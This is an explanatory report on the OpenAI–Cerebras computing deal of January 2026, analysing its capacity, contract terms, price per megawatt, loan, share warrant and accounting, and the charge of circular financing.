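# The OpenAI–Cerebras computing deal of January 2026

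## What OpenAI and Cerebras announced in January 2026

On January 14, 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and the chipmaker Cerebras Systems announced a contract under which OpenAI buys 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras. Cerebras is to bring the capacity into service in stages through 2028, and OpenAI plans to use it to make its AI models answer faster. Much of the interest in the deal comes from the fact that it does not include Nvidia, whose processors dominate AI computing.

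Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015. The company builds large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and then write text themselves. It sells subscriptions to individuals and offices and charges software developers by usage. In January 2026 it counted more than 900 million weekly users; by September, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* put the number at a billion. Altman, the chief executive, personally invested in Cerebras in its early years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI commits to buying $10B+ worth of AI compute capacity from Cerebras* (2026).

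Cerebras, of Sunnyvale in California, also dates from 2015. Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer, a disc about as wide as a dinner plate, into many processors, but Cerebras makes the whole wafer into one. For years few customers wanted these processors, and Cerebras (2026) concedes in the prospectus for its share offering that its early products "struggled to find a home". A single customer, the Abu Dhabi firm G42, accounted for 87% of sales in the first half of 2024, and Cerebras withdrew its first attempt at a stock-market listing in October 2025. Revenue still grew, from $290.3 million in 2024 to $510.0 million in 2025. Cerebras listed in May 2026, at $185 a share. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) gives revenue of $210.8 million for the third quarter, about two-thirds of it from cloud and other services, and Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft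 deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, reported a 17% jump in the share price in November. The OpenAI contract came before the listing, in January. The first press reports valued it at $10 billion or more, about twenty times Cerebras's 2025 revenue.

### What happens when someone asks ChatGPT a question

The Cerebras contract is for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' questions. Most of the learning behind those answers happens months earlier, during training, when OpenAI runs vast amounts of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts text well. OpenAI trains a given model once or a few times, but it pays for inference with every question, so the bill grows with the number of users and the length of what they ask for.

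The model writes its response in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. It produces them in order, each one depending on those before it. Latency is the time the user waits for a response, and for a long answer it depends mostly on how many tokens the model writes and how fast. For example, a 500-token answer would take ten seconds at 50 tokens per second and less than one second at fifteen times that speed.

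Waiting ten seconds for advice on a carpet is fine, especially since the text appears as the model writes it, and 50 tokens a second is already faster than most people read. The wait becomes a problem when the model writes a lot of text that nobody reads. Many current models "reason" first, working through a problem in text before they answer. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task by itself, can produce even more text, because it may write code, run it, look at the error and try again dozens of times. If such a job needs 50,000 tokens, generating the text alone takes almost 17 minutes at 50 tokens a second, compared with a little over a minute at 750.

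Throughput, the other measure of speed, is the total number of tokens a system produces per second for all its users. A machine that serves a hundred people at 50 tokens a second each has a throughput of 5,000 tokens a second. One that serves four people at 750 each has a throughput of only 3,000, but each person waits a fifteenth as long for an answer of the same length. Throughput largely determines what an answer costs the operator, while the user notices only latency. A supplier can therefore have by far the fastest system for a single user but not the cheapest one, and a company that advertises "speed" could mean either measure.

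Much of the world's inference runs on graphics processors, or GPUs, and Nvidia is the leading seller. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images on a screen by doing many small calculations at the same time, which language models also require. Cerebras offers its wafer-sized chip as a faster alternative for inference, and it attributes the speed to how quickly data can travel between the chip's memory and its processing cores.

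### How much 750 megawatts is

A megawatt is a million watts of electric power. The industry has come to measure computing capacity in megawatts because electricity and cooling limit how many machines a data centre can hold. Power also gives buyers a common unit for machines that are otherwise hard to compare, since a Cerebras wafer and a GPU are too different for a count of chips to mean much. But megawatts don't measure the work done. Two 750-megawatt data centres can produce very different numbers of tokens, depending on the chips, the model and how the operator balances latency against throughput, so nobody can work out from the announcement how many questions the capacity OpenAI bought can answer.

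A large nuclear reactor generates roughly 1,000 megawatts, or one gigawatt. OpenAI's own computing capacity is a better comparison. Four days after the announcement, Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, put the company's total at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. The Cerebras capacity is thus larger than OpenAI's total in 2024 and about two-fifths of its total in 2025.

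That comparison somewhat overstates the deal's size, because the 750 megawatts arrive over three years in which OpenAI's other capacity is growing too. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) cites an earlier commitment to secure 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029 under Stargate, the company's data-centre programme. The Cerebras deal equals 7.5% of that figure, which makes it a moderate order for OpenAI, though a very large one for Cerebras.

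### What the companies stated and what unnamed sources added

OpenAI (2026) announced that it was adding "750MW of ultra low-latency AI compute" to its platform. The capacity would come online in several instalments through 2028, and OpenAI would integrate it into its systems in phases. The announcement does not give a price or name any product that would run on the new machines.

Cerebras (2026) published a longer and more enthusiastic statement on the same day. It gave the same figure of 750 megawatts, to be deployed in stages beginning in 2026, and called the result the largest high-speed inference deployment in the world. Cerebras also claimed that language models on its hardware respond "up to 15× faster than GPU-based systems", a claim that does not appear on OpenAI's page. That figure is a maximum, and Cerebras explained in a footnote that such comparisons rest on third-party benchmarks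 or internal testing and that the gain may vary with the workload, configuration, date and model. Cerebras gave no price either.

Press reports are clearer about who would own and run the machines. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) cites a joint statement by the companies that Cerebras would host the infrastructure. Kachwala and Hu's Reuters report, *OpenAI signs $10 billion computing deal with Nvidia challenger Cerebras* (2026), adds that Cerebras would build or lease data centres, fill them with its chips and sell OpenAI a cloud service. OpenAI is therefore renting the use of computers, and Cerebras has to find the buildings and electricity for them. SiliconANGLE reported that Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, told CNBC his company had more than enough capacity for OpenAI's needs. That is hard to take at face value, because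 the two companies were at the same time describing infrastructure still to be built.

The reported price of more than $10 billion came from anonymous sources. In an early version of the Reuters story, *OpenAI to buy compute capacity from Cerebras in latest AI deal*, Kachwala (2026) took the figure from The Wall Street Journal, which cited people familiar with the matter. The fuller report by Kachwala and Hu attributes it to Reuters's own source, and Bloomberg also cites people familiar with the matter. The agreement between three newsrooms is some evidence for the figure, though the same few people may have talked to all three. In May the Cerebras prospectus put the value at more than $20 billion, so the earlier figure was correct as a minimum but too low by a factor of two as an estimate.

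In a smaller discrepancy, OpenAI's page and the Cerebras statement both give the capacity as 750 megawatts, while both Reuters versions and The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $10 billion deal with Cerebras Systems* have OpenAI buying "up to" 750. The phrase probably spread from the Journal's report, which insideHPC's *Cerebras Scores $10B Deal with OpenAI* (2026) summarises in the same terms. The difference matters because "up to 750" is a maximum and OpenAI might take much less, while a plain 750 suggests a fixed quantity. The prospectus omits "up to" and states that OpenAI "has agreed to deploy 750 megawatts".

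### OpenAI's reason, and how anyone could test it

OpenAI justified the purchase by arguing that people who get answers without a wait use AI more, spend longer with it and give it more valuable work. Its announcement describes a loop behind every hard question or coding job, in which the user sends a request, the model thinks and something comes back. Sachin Katti, an infrastructure executive at OpenAI, presented the deal as part of a portfolio that "matches the right systems to the right workloads", with Cerebras reserved for low latency. Cerebras makes the same argument about users in almost the same words in its prospectus, but this adds no evidence because Cerebras is OpenAI's supplier and was selling shares.

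The press reported two other motives, neither of which appears in OpenAI's announcement. According to the Journal, as quoted by insideHPC, OpenAI's executives had said repeatedly that they faced a severe shortage of computing resources, and the company was looking for cheaper and more efficient alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Both motives are plausible, and the first has support from inside the company. Friar calls compute the scarcest resource in AI and argues that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute". Her figures show annualised revenue rising from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, about tenfold, while capacity rose 9.5 times. Three years of figures cannot show whether capacity drove revenue, since a company with more customers also buys more computers. But if OpenAI's managers believe what Friar wrote, they had a reason to buy 750 megawatts from almost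 any supplier that could deliver them, whether its chips were fast or slow. The shortage does not explain why they would choose an unusual chip from a small supplier, but the chip's speed might.

A company can test whether faster answers make people use a service more, and Google did so with its search engine long ago. Brutlag (2009), in *Speed Matters for Google Web Search*, describes how Google slowed the results page for one group of users, left a second group alone and compared how much the two searched. Google Research's *Speed Matters* reports that delays of 100 to 400 milliseconds cut the number of searches per user by 0.2% to 0.6%, averaged over four or six weeks. The delay caused the drop, since Google changed nothing else.

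Cerebras cites this history in its prospectus, saying that in search "even tiny delays significantly reduce" satisfaction, searching and revenue. Google did measure a reduction, but it was well under one percent and came from delays of a fraction of a second on a page that people expect at once. Cutting a coding agent's run from 17 minutes to one is a much larger change, and it could alter what people attempt. It could also matter less than the ratio suggests, if people simply start the job and do something else while it runs. The Google result can't settle that question. It does suggest that long automated work is a stronger case for Cerebras hardware than ordinary chat, which fits Katti's remark to the Journal that OpenAI was particularly interested in using Cerebras for coding.

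OpenAI could test directly whether speed matters to users by randomly assigning them to a faster or slower version of the same model, then comparing how often they return and how much they spend. The announcement describes no such trial. A rougher test is whether customers pay extra for the faster version, which would show that the speed is worth at least the price difference to them. Usage figures for a fast product are weaker evidence, because the people who choose it are likely to be heavy users already.

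The deal's other claims can be checked against other records. Independent measurements of the same model on both kinds of hardware can test the claimed fifteenfold speedup, provided they report throughput and cost as well as the speed one user sees. Cerebras's quarterly accounts can show whether capacity is arriving on schedule, since a cloud supplier books revenue as it delivers the service. Documents written before the companies had anything to promote are better evidence of motive than statements made on the day of the announcement. The Decoder notes that court papers from the legal fight between Altman and Elon Musk show OpenAI and Cerebras considering a partnership as early as 2017. The best evidence of the price, and of whether OpenAI must take all 750 megawatts or only has the option to, is the contract itself and Cerebras's description of it to investors, where a false statement carries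 legal penalties.

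## The contract terms in Cerebras's securities filings

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States have to describe the contracts their business depends on, and Cerebras depends heavily on its contract with OpenAI. Cerebras (2026) set out the main terms in the final prospectus for its share offering, dated May 13. Cerebras signed the contract, formally called the master relationship agreement, in December 2025 with OpenAI OpCo, LLC, OpenAI's operating company. The Information, drawing on the securities filings, gave the exact date as December 24, three weeks before the companies announced the deal.

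Cerebras also filed its most important contracts as exhibits, though the rules let a company remove passages that are not material and that it treats as confidential. BamSEC's *Cerebras Systems Inc*, an index of those exhibits, lists a 23-page document with such passages removed, just before the promissory note for OpenAI's loan to Cerebras. The document is untitled in the index, but its position suggests that it is the master relationship agreement. The summary in the prospectus is easier to follow than a contract would be, but one party to the deal wrote it and left out many of the numbers, such as the delivery dates and the fee for each instalment.

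### What each company has to do

OpenAI has to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity, the "committed capacity", and Cerebras has to deliver it. Some January reports were therefore wrong to say "up to" 750 megawatts. OpenAI can't decide to stop at 400 megawatts, for example, if its plans change. It could still end up with less than 750 megawatts if Cerebras fails to perform or the two companies renegotiate.

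Cerebras is to deliver the capacity in tranches, each with its own date, from 2026 through 2028. The first 250 megawatts consists of more than one tranche. Each tranche runs for three or four years, and OpenAI can extend it to a total of up to five years. A tranche that starts at the end of 2028 could therefore run until the end of 2033.

Only OpenAI can choose to extend the contract, and that option is valuable because AI hardware ages quickly. In 2029 OpenAI can compare the chips then on sale with three-year-old Cerebras machines and decide whether the older machines are still worth the fee. Cerebras spreads the cost of its data-centre computers over three to five years in its accounts. If OpenAI leaves after three years, Cerebras may own machines whose cost it has not yet recovered, and it will have to find another customer for them.

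OpenAI pays fees as Cerebras delivers each tranche of capacity. From then on the arrangement is take-or-pay, meaning that OpenAI pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. OpenAI plans to integrate the capacity in phases, and it has a reason to move its models onto the machines quickly because a slow integration would leave it paying for idle ones.

On top of the fees, OpenAI reimburses Cerebras for certain data-centre costs, which accountants call pass-through costs. Cerebras lists building work in leased premises, monthly rent, security, and power and other utilities. If electricity prices rise, OpenAI bears the increase, at least for the costs the contract covers. Cerebras records the reimbursements as both revenue and a cost, so they increase its sales but not its profit.

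Payment on delivery is hard on a small supplier like Cerebras, which has to order wafers, build machines and secure buildings before it earns the first fee. At the end of 2025 it held about $1.3 billion in cash and securities, while the contract was worth at least fifteen times that by its own valuation. OpenAI's loan of about $1 billion in January 2026 eased the problem, and the share offering in May raised another $6.4 billion before the banks' commission.

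The contract appears to let OpenAI take some of the capacity as hardware, not only as the hosted cloud service that reporters described in January. Cerebras warns investors that the split of its revenue between hardware and cloud services will depend on how OpenAI chooses to have the capacity delivered. Cerebras still expects the contract to raise the share of cloud services considerably, so it evidently expects to host most of the capacity.

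OpenAI is also buying engineering work. The contract covers "related services", including joint development, and Cerebras's founders write in the prospectus that the two companies have agreed to design future models for future Cerebras hardware together. This suggests that OpenAI may have chosen Cerebras for its unusual speed, since a company that was merely short of computing power would have little reason to shape its models around one small supplier's next chip. But the evidence is weak until a product results, because the founders' letter is promotional and its sentence about joint development names no model or date.

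### The option on another 1.25 gigawatts

OpenAI has the option, but no obligation, to buy a further 1.25 gigawatts, the "additional capacity", for deployment in tranches by the end of 2030. Buying all of it would bring the total to 2 gigawatts. The two companies would still have to agree on the delivery dates.

An option like this burdens Cerebras even if OpenAI never uses it, because Cerebras has to plan its factories and leases around a possible order nearly twice the size of the committed one. OpenAI gets a claim on a scarce product and can see how the first machines perform before deciding whether to use the option.

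In *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, Burke (2026) expects OpenAI to need the extra capacity. Burke argues that if OpenAI's coding product on Cerebras chips spreads as ChatGPT did, demand could fill all 750 megawatts within 18 to 24 months, and the 2 gigawatts would then be a minimum rather than a maximum. Burke was writing in April 2026, so that period would end between October 2027 and April 2028, but Cerebras has until the end of 2028 to finish delivering. Strong demand could fill each tranche as it arrives, and could persuade OpenAI to exercise the option early, but it can't fill machines that Cerebras hasn't installed. Burke also contrasts the 18 to 24 months with a "three-to-four-year timeline" in the filing, but in the prospectus, three or four years is how long each tranche runs after delivery, not how soon OpenAI will fill it.

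### What happens if Cerebras is late

The contract requires Cerebras to deliver the tranches by set dates, across a specified number of data centres, with a minimum capacity. OpenAI can terminate part or all of the agreement if Cerebras misses the dates or falls far enough short of agreed service levels, which in such contracts usually cover things like how much of the time a system must be running. Cerebras does not disclose how late a tranche has to be, or how poor the service, before OpenAI can terminate. If OpenAI could cancel after a week's delay, the $20 billion would be quite uncertain, whereas it would rarely be able to use a right that required a year's delay.

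Delay is a realistic possibility, for several reasons given in the prospectus. Cerebras leases space in data centres that other companies control. It says that it has had disputes with data-centre providers and that some sites were ready later than planned. It buys some components from a single supplier, and its suppliers generally have no long-term commitments to reserve manufacturing capacity for it. Cerebras has therefore promised OpenAI specific dates without matching promises from some of the landlords and manufacturers it relies on. Burke adds that Cerebras has never run data centres near this scale, and that the contract turns a company that shipped hardware into a very large cloud operator.

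Whether OpenAI would use its right to terminate depends on the market at the time. While computing power is scarce, a late tranche is better than none, so OpenAI would probably press for a concession and keep waiting. If computing power became plentiful and cheap, a missed date would let OpenAI out of a commitment it no longer wanted. The prospectus correctly calls the commitment contractually binding, but that description alone makes the money sound safer than it is, because take-or-pay protects Cerebras against a fall in demand only as long as Cerebras delivers on time.

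Cerebras has also made lease commitments that run longer than OpenAI's commitments to it. In March 2026 it signed a ten-year lease for a data centre in Canada, with expected minimum payments of about $2.2 billion. The note on the lease in its accounts doesn't name a customer, so it is unclear whether the building is for OpenAI. OpenAI's longest possible term for a tranche is five years. OpenAI reimburses Cerebras for rent on the capacity it uses, but after OpenAI leaves a site, Cerebras would have to find another customer for the computers or pay the rent itself. Cerebras acknowledges that its data-centre contracts run longer than its agreements with inference customers and are hard to end early.

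Less is public about what Cerebras can do if OpenAI fails to meet its obligations. Under the loan terms, Cerebras may have to repay the loan at once if the agreement ends for any reason except a serious breach by OpenAI that OpenAI has not put right. This exception implies that the agreement can end over such a breach, in which case its ending would not trigger immediate repayment. But termination would be a poor remedy for Cerebras, which expects OpenAI to provide a large part of its revenue for several years. If OpenAI ran short of money, Cerebras would more likely accept later or smaller payments than end the agreement.

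### The competitors Cerebras may not serve

The agreement also bars Cerebras from selling certain products and services to certain competitors of OpenAI, and from supporting or collaborating with them. The contract lists these competitors, but Cerebras does not name them in its prospectus. It says only that exclusivity terms in its customer contracts may keep it from doing business with major technology companies that are leading participants in AI. An obvious guess is that the list includes Anthropic and Google, whose models compete directly with OpenAI's.

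Cerebras's other customers offer only a little evidence of which companies are on the list. Amazon's cloud division signed a term sheet with Cerebras in March 2026 to put Cerebras machines in its own data centres, so Amazon is evidently free to buy at least those. Amazon could still be on the list, because the restriction applies to "certain products and services" and may not cover this sale. The signing also doesn't show what Amazon may do with the machines, such as whether it may run an OpenAI rival's models on them.

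The clause is better evidence of OpenAI's motives than most of what the two companies have published, because one side had to concede it to the other. Cerebras gave up potential customers, including some of the world's largest buyers of AI hardware. OpenAI would seem to have little reason to want such a term if a Cerebras megawatt were interchangeable with any other, since a rival that Cerebras turned away could buy GPUs instead. OpenAI must have seen some value in keeping these particular machines from its rivals, probably because of their speed. But Cerebras can build only a limited number of machines a year, so a ban on sales to large competitors also protects OpenAI's access to supply. Amazon obtained its own exclusivity terms in the March term sheet, which suggests that big customers routinely ask Cerebras for them. The clause therefore supports the view that OpenAI wanted fast inference,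 but doesn't rule out that it only wanted to be served first.

The clause makes the termination risk worse for Cerebras. If OpenAI cancelled some tranches but kept others, the exclusivity terms might well stay in force. Cerebras would then have to resell the idle machines but could not offer them to some of the companies most able to use them.

### From $10 billion to $20 billion

In January, Bloomberg and others reported a price of more than $10 billion. In April, the website Claw Times, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI had committed $20 billion or more and that the arrangement included an equity stake in Cerebras. The higher figure made it look as though OpenAI had doubled its order.

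The filings support a different explanation, that the deal was worth more than $20 billion from the start and the January figure was too low. Cerebras first filed publicly for its share offering on April 17. That day, SiliconANGLE's *AI chip developer Cerebras Systems files to go public* (2026) reported from the filing that the December 2025 agreement for 750 megawatts was worth more than $20 billion, and that this did not include the option on 1.25 gigawatts. The founders' letter in the final prospectus gives the same value for the deal announced in January, and Cerebras (2026) repeated it in June with its first-quarter results, again for 750 megawatts. The quantity did not change, as it would have if the order had doubled.

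Cerebras's description of the deal can be checked against its remaining performance obligations, the value of sales it has contracted but not yet delivered. Accounting rules require it to report this figure, which stood at $24.6 billion on December 31, 2025, one week after the signing. Cerebras attributes "a significant amount" of this to OpenAI without giving the exact share.

A price of $10 billion for all 750 megawatts doesn't fit Cerebras's accounts, but a price above $20 billion fits easily. If the fees came to only $10 billion, the other $14.6 billion of the $24.6 billion total would have to come from elsewhere. Cerebras's two largest customers in 2025, a university in Abu Dhabi (62% of revenue) and G42 (24%), together paid about $440 million that year. Even ten years of orders from both at that rate, a very generous assumption, would account for only $4.4 billion. Amazon can't account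 for the rest because it signed its term sheet in March 2026. The remaining $10.2 billion would have to be pass-through costs for rent, building work and power, which Cerebras included in the total only for the first 250 megawatts. Those costs would come to about $41 million per megawatt, three times what OpenAI would be paying for the computers themselves.

The notes to Cerebras's accounts make it unlikely that OpenAI signed a smaller contract in December and enlarged it soon afterwards, with Cerebras counting the larger version when it prepared the accounts. Cerebras reviewed events up to March 31, 2026 and listed those important enough to disclose, including OpenAI's loan, a sale of shares to investors, grants to executives, the Canadian lease and the Amazon term sheet. The list does not include an extra $10 billion from OpenAI, though an increase that large from the company's most important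 customer would surely belong on it.

A $10 billion enlargement of the deal in April would have appeared in Cerebras's later results. In its second-quarter results, published in August, Cerebras (2026) reported remaining performance obligations of $25.4 billion, only $0.8 billion more than at the end of 2025. Deliveries reduce this figure, but first-quarter revenue was only $193.4 million, far too little to offset such an addition.

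The $20 billion probably does not cover the full 2 gigawatts, which include OpenAI's option. Remaining performance obligations cover what customers have contracted to buy, so the $24.6 billion should not include capacity that OpenAI may choose to buy. The 750-megawatt commitment must therefore account for most of that sum.

None of this shows where the $10 billion figure came from. The reporters' sources may have chosen a number that was safe to repeat, or they may have known only an earlier draft or part of the order. OpenAI does not appear to have changed its mind about Cerebras between January and April. It had agreed to the full amount before Cerebras delivered any machines under the contract, so the April figure is not evidence that OpenAI was pleased with the first ones.

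### The price per megawatt

Dividing $20 billion by 750 megawatts gives about $26.7 million per megawatt. OpenAI gets the use of each megawatt for a limited time, so the annual price is more informative. That price is $8.9 million per megawatt if every tranche runs for three years and $6.7 million if every tranche runs for four. Cerebras does not disclose how many tranches have each term, but if the total is exactly $20 billion, the average lies between these two figures.

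The phrase "more than $20 billion" gives no upper limit, but Cerebras's accounts suggest one for the fees. Its total for all customers was $24.6 billion, so the fees it counted for OpenAI's 750 megawatts can't be higher.

| Assumed total for 750 megawatts | Per megawatt | Per megawatt per year, three-year terms | Per megawatt per year, four-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (January press reports) | $13.3 million | $4.4 million | $3.3 million |
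| $20 billion (the minimum in the prospectus) | $26.7 million | $8.9 million | $6.7 million |
| $24.6 billion (all of Cerebras's contracted sales) | $32.8 million | $10.9 million | $8.2 million |

At the rate implied by the $20 billion price, all 1.25 gigawatts of additional capacity would cost OpenAI about $33 billion. This figure is only illustrative, because the option's price is not public and the companies may have agreed on a volume discount.

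These figures may leave out a good deal, including pass-through costs. Cerebras does not say whether its valuation of more than $20 billion includes these costs. It says the $24.6 billion includes them for the first 250 megawatts but not for the other 500, because the costs for those 500 depend on factors outside its control and it can't yet estimate them reliably. If Cerebras delivers everything, OpenAI will therefore pay it more than the accounts showed at the end of 2025.

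Electricity costs give a rough idea of how much more. One megawatt running continuously for a year uses 8.76 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $0.6 million at an assumed 7 cents each. That is 7% to 9% of the yearly price per megawatt at $20 billion. For the 500 megawatts that Cerebras left out, electricity would add roughly $1 billion over three or four years. Rent and building work would add to that, and could easily cost more than the electricity.

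The simple division also doesn't account for the engineering work that OpenAI gets under the same agreement. Operators also count megawatts differently. Some count only the power that reaches the computers, and others count all the power that enters the building, including the power for cooling, so the same machines can have two different prices per megawatt. Comparing the result with what OpenAI pays other suppliers is meaningful only if both prices use the same definition and both include, or both exclude, the building and the electricity.

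If OpenAI extends the tranches, it will presumably pay for the extra years, which would raise the total without adding any megawatts. Along with the contract, Cerebras gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares for almost nothing, and each share OpenAI earns lowers the real price of the computing power.

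## The loan and the share warrant

The warrant and OpenAI's January loan to Cerebras both change what OpenAI effectively pays for the computing, and they have opened the deal to the criticism that the two companies are passing money back and forth.

### A loan that Cerebras can repay in computing

Cerebras's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report for January to March, lists the loan as $1,004.6 million. The money went into a restricted bank account, and Cerebras may spend it only on permitted uses, mainly the buildings and machines it needs to serve OpenAI. Cerebras's restricted cash rose by $800 million over the quarter, so most of the loan was probably unspent at the end of March.

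Cerebras must repay the loan in equal instalments over three years, starting after it delivers the last part of the first 250 megawatts and finishing by December 31, 2032. The interest rate is 6%, or about $60 million a year on the full balance. Cerebras can also repay in computing capacity, hardware or other services. OpenAI can then deduct the price of these from the loan instead of paying for them, and it waives the interest on the amount repaid this way.

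The companies seem to intend for Cerebras to repay the whole loan in computing, which would make it an interest-free advance payment of about 5% of a $20 billion contract. By March 31 Cerebras had repaid nothing in cash, but OpenAI had deducted $21.6 million of its bills from the loan, leaving $982.9 million outstanding. Cerebras classed $621.3 million of this as current debt, meaning it expected to settle that amount within a year. This is much faster than the three-year schedule requires, presumably because Cerebras expected OpenAI to keep deducting its bills as capacity arrived.

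Cerebras accounts for the free credit as part of the price. In the first quarter, it recorded $18.9 million of non-cash interest and added the same amount to deferred revenue, which it will report as sales when it delivers the computing. A customer who pays early benefits the supplier, and the accounting therefore values the computing at slightly more than the cash price.

OpenAI can demand the whole balance immediately, with accrued interest, if the contract ends for any reason other than OpenAI's own serious breach. It can also do so after certain "trigger events", which Cerebras does not define in its prospectus. In either case, OpenAI can take control of the money left in the account by telling the bank to stop following Cerebras's instructions.

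These terms could have ruined Cerebras early in 2026. If it had delivered late and OpenAI had cancelled, Cerebras would have lost its largest contract and owed up to $1 billion in the same week, after spending some of the money on machines for OpenAI. The danger has been much smaller since the share offering in May. OpenAI also carries some risk, because the loan is secured by the bank account and the money in it, so any part that Cerebras spends on machines no longer has collateral.

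### How OpenAI earns the shares

A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. Cerebras issued one to OpenAI in December 2025, together with the contract, for 33,445,026 shares at $0.00001 each. Buying all of them would cost OpenAI about $334, so the warrant is in effect a promise of free shares. The shares vest in several tranches, meaning that OpenAI becomes entitled to buy them in stages.

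OpenAI earned 4,459,337 shares, or 13% of the total, in January 2026 when Cerebras received the loan. OpenAI did not have to buy any computing first.

Another 5,574,171 shares, about 17%, vest when Cerebras's market value exceeds $40 billion or when Cerebras receives certain fee payments from OpenAI. The market value is calculated from the average share price over 30 days, and Cerebras does not disclose the size of the payments. OpenAI can therefore earn this tranche without making those payments if Cerebras's share price rises enough.

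The remaining 23,411,518 shares, 70% of the total, vest in stages as Cerebras delivers computing capacity. Some depend on the additional capacity, and the warrant vests in full only if OpenAI buys all 2 gigawatts. According to the prospectus, these shares vest "on certain committed delivery dates", which could mean the promised dates even if Cerebras misses them. The quarterly report refers to delivery itself, which makes more sense, because otherwise Cerebras would hand over shares for computers it had not supplied.

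At the end of 2025, Cerebras had to judge which tranches would probably vest. It included the shares tied to the loan, the market value or fees, and the 750 megawatts, but not those tied to the additional capacity. Cerebras was evidently less confident than Burke that OpenAI would use the option, though "not probable" in accounting doesn't mean unlikely.

In July 2026 OpenAI exercised the warrant for 10,033,508 shares, about 4.2% of the company. That number equals the shares tied to the loan plus those tied to the market value or fees, so both tranches had vested by then. The larger tranche probably vested because of the market value. Cerebras had about 226.5 million shares outstanding in June, worth $41.9 billion at the offering price of $185. The shares began trading in mid-May, so a 30-day average would have ended in June, shortly before OpenAI exercised the warrant. OpenAI may also have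 paid enough fees by then, but Cerebras recorded only $16.9 million of revenue from it in the first quarter.

The Class N shares carry no votes, so OpenAI can't use them to influence who runs Cerebras. It has far more leverage as a customer, through its right to terminate and its say over delivery dates. OpenAI can still profit from the shares, because a Class N share normally becomes an ordinary voting share when its owner sells it. The right to buy shares ends in December 2035 or five business days after the companies' last commitments to each other under the contract expire, whichever comes first.

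### How much the shares lower the price

When Cerebras issued the warrant, it valued it at $82.02 a share. At that value, all 33.4 million shares were worth $2.74 billion, or 13.7% of $20 billion. The valuation looks reasonable because investors paid $89.02 a share in January for preferred stock, which usually has some advantages over common stock.

A discount of 13.7% is too high, however, because it compares the value of shares that OpenAI can earn only by buying 2 gigawatts with the price of the committed 750 megawatts. Cerebras does not disclose how many shares vest with the 750 megawatts. If the 23.4 million delivery shares are spread evenly over the 2 gigawatts, about 8.8 million vest with the 750 megawatts. OpenAI would then earn 18.8 million shares in all, worth $1.54 billion, for a discount of 7.7%.

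| Shares counted | Price of the computing | Discount at $82.02 a share | Discount at $185 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 million, exercised in July 2026 | $20 billion for 750 megawatts | 4.1% | 9.3% |
| 18.8 million, if delivery shares are spread evenly | $20 billion for 750 megawatts | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| All 33.4 million | $53.3 billion for 2 gigawatts, at the same rate | 5.1% | 11.6% |

OpenAI's shares had become more valuable by the time of the offering. At the offering price of $185 a share, the 10 million shares it had the right to buy for about $100 in total were worth $1.86 billion. Cerebras paid no cash for this gain, but issuing the shares reduces the other shareholders' stakes in the company. If OpenAI earned every share under the warrant, it would own about 13% of Cerebras, counting only the shares outstanding in June.

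The shares also give OpenAI a small reason to buy the additional capacity. If the delivery shares are spread evenly, each extra megawatt brings OpenAI about 11,700 shares, worth $2.2 million at $185 each. A megawatt costs roughly $26.7 million at the current contract rate, so the shares amount to a rebate of about 8%. That might lead OpenAI to choose Cerebras over a similar supplier, but it would be unlikely to lead OpenAI to buy computers it did not need.

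### Contra-revenue

When a company gives a customer shares as part of a sale, accounting rules generally treat the shares as a discount. The company subtracts their value, called contra-revenue, from its reported revenue. Without this rule, a company could sell $100 of goods, give the buyer $100 of shares and report $100 of revenue, even though the buyer had in effect paid nothing.

Suppose a supplier agrees to provide $1,000 of computing over several years and gives the customer shares worth $80. In the first year it delivers a quarter of the computing and collects $250 in cash. It subtracts a quarter of the value of the shares, $20, and reports revenue of $230. By the end of the contract it has collected $1,000 in cash and reported $920 in revenue.

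Suppose the share price doubles soon after the contract is signed. The customer now holds shares worth $160, so the computing has cost it a net $840. The supplier still reports $920 in sales, because it uses the shares' value on the day it granted them. Cerebras likewise subtracts $82.02 from its sales for each share OpenAI earns, although investors paid $185 a share in the May offering. Its reported sales to OpenAI are therefore higher than if it used the offering price.

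Cerebras records the value of vested shares as an asset, like prepaid rent. As it reports the related sales, it reduces the asset and subtracts the value from those sales. The shares OpenAI earned through the loan added $365.8 million to this asset. For the warrants on Cerebras's books in March, the deductions will continue through October 2031. In the first quarter, Cerebras deducted $0.8 million from its sales to OpenAI, about 4.5% of those sales before the deduction. By the third quarter, the deduction for all customers' warrants had grown to $36.4 million, 24/7 Wall St. reported.

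### The charge of circular financing

Critics of AI deals use the term "circular financing" when companies that trade with each other also fund each other, which may make sales look larger than real demand. In the usual example, a supplier lends a customer $100, and the customer spends it on the supplier's products. The supplier reports $100 of sales, but until the customer repays the loan, it has only received its own money back. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both the sale and the loan.

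Applied to OpenAI and Cerebras, the argument would run like this:

1. OpenAI lends money to Cerebras.
2. Cerebras gives OpenAI shares for almost nothing.
3. OpenAI buys Cerebras's computing, and the order makes Cerebras's shares, including OpenAI's, more valuable.
4. Without the loan and the shares, OpenAI would not have placed the order, or would have placed a much smaller one.
5. Cerebras's sales to OpenAI therefore overstate the demand for its computers.

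Cerebras's filings confirm the loan, the shares and the purchase. The order very probably raised the share price too, because contracted sales of $24.6 billion, most of them to OpenAI, are an obvious reason to pay more for a company with $510 million of annual revenue. Other things also affected the price between January and May, including the agreement with Amazon and investors' appetite for AI companies, so the filings can't show how much of the rise was due to OpenAI.

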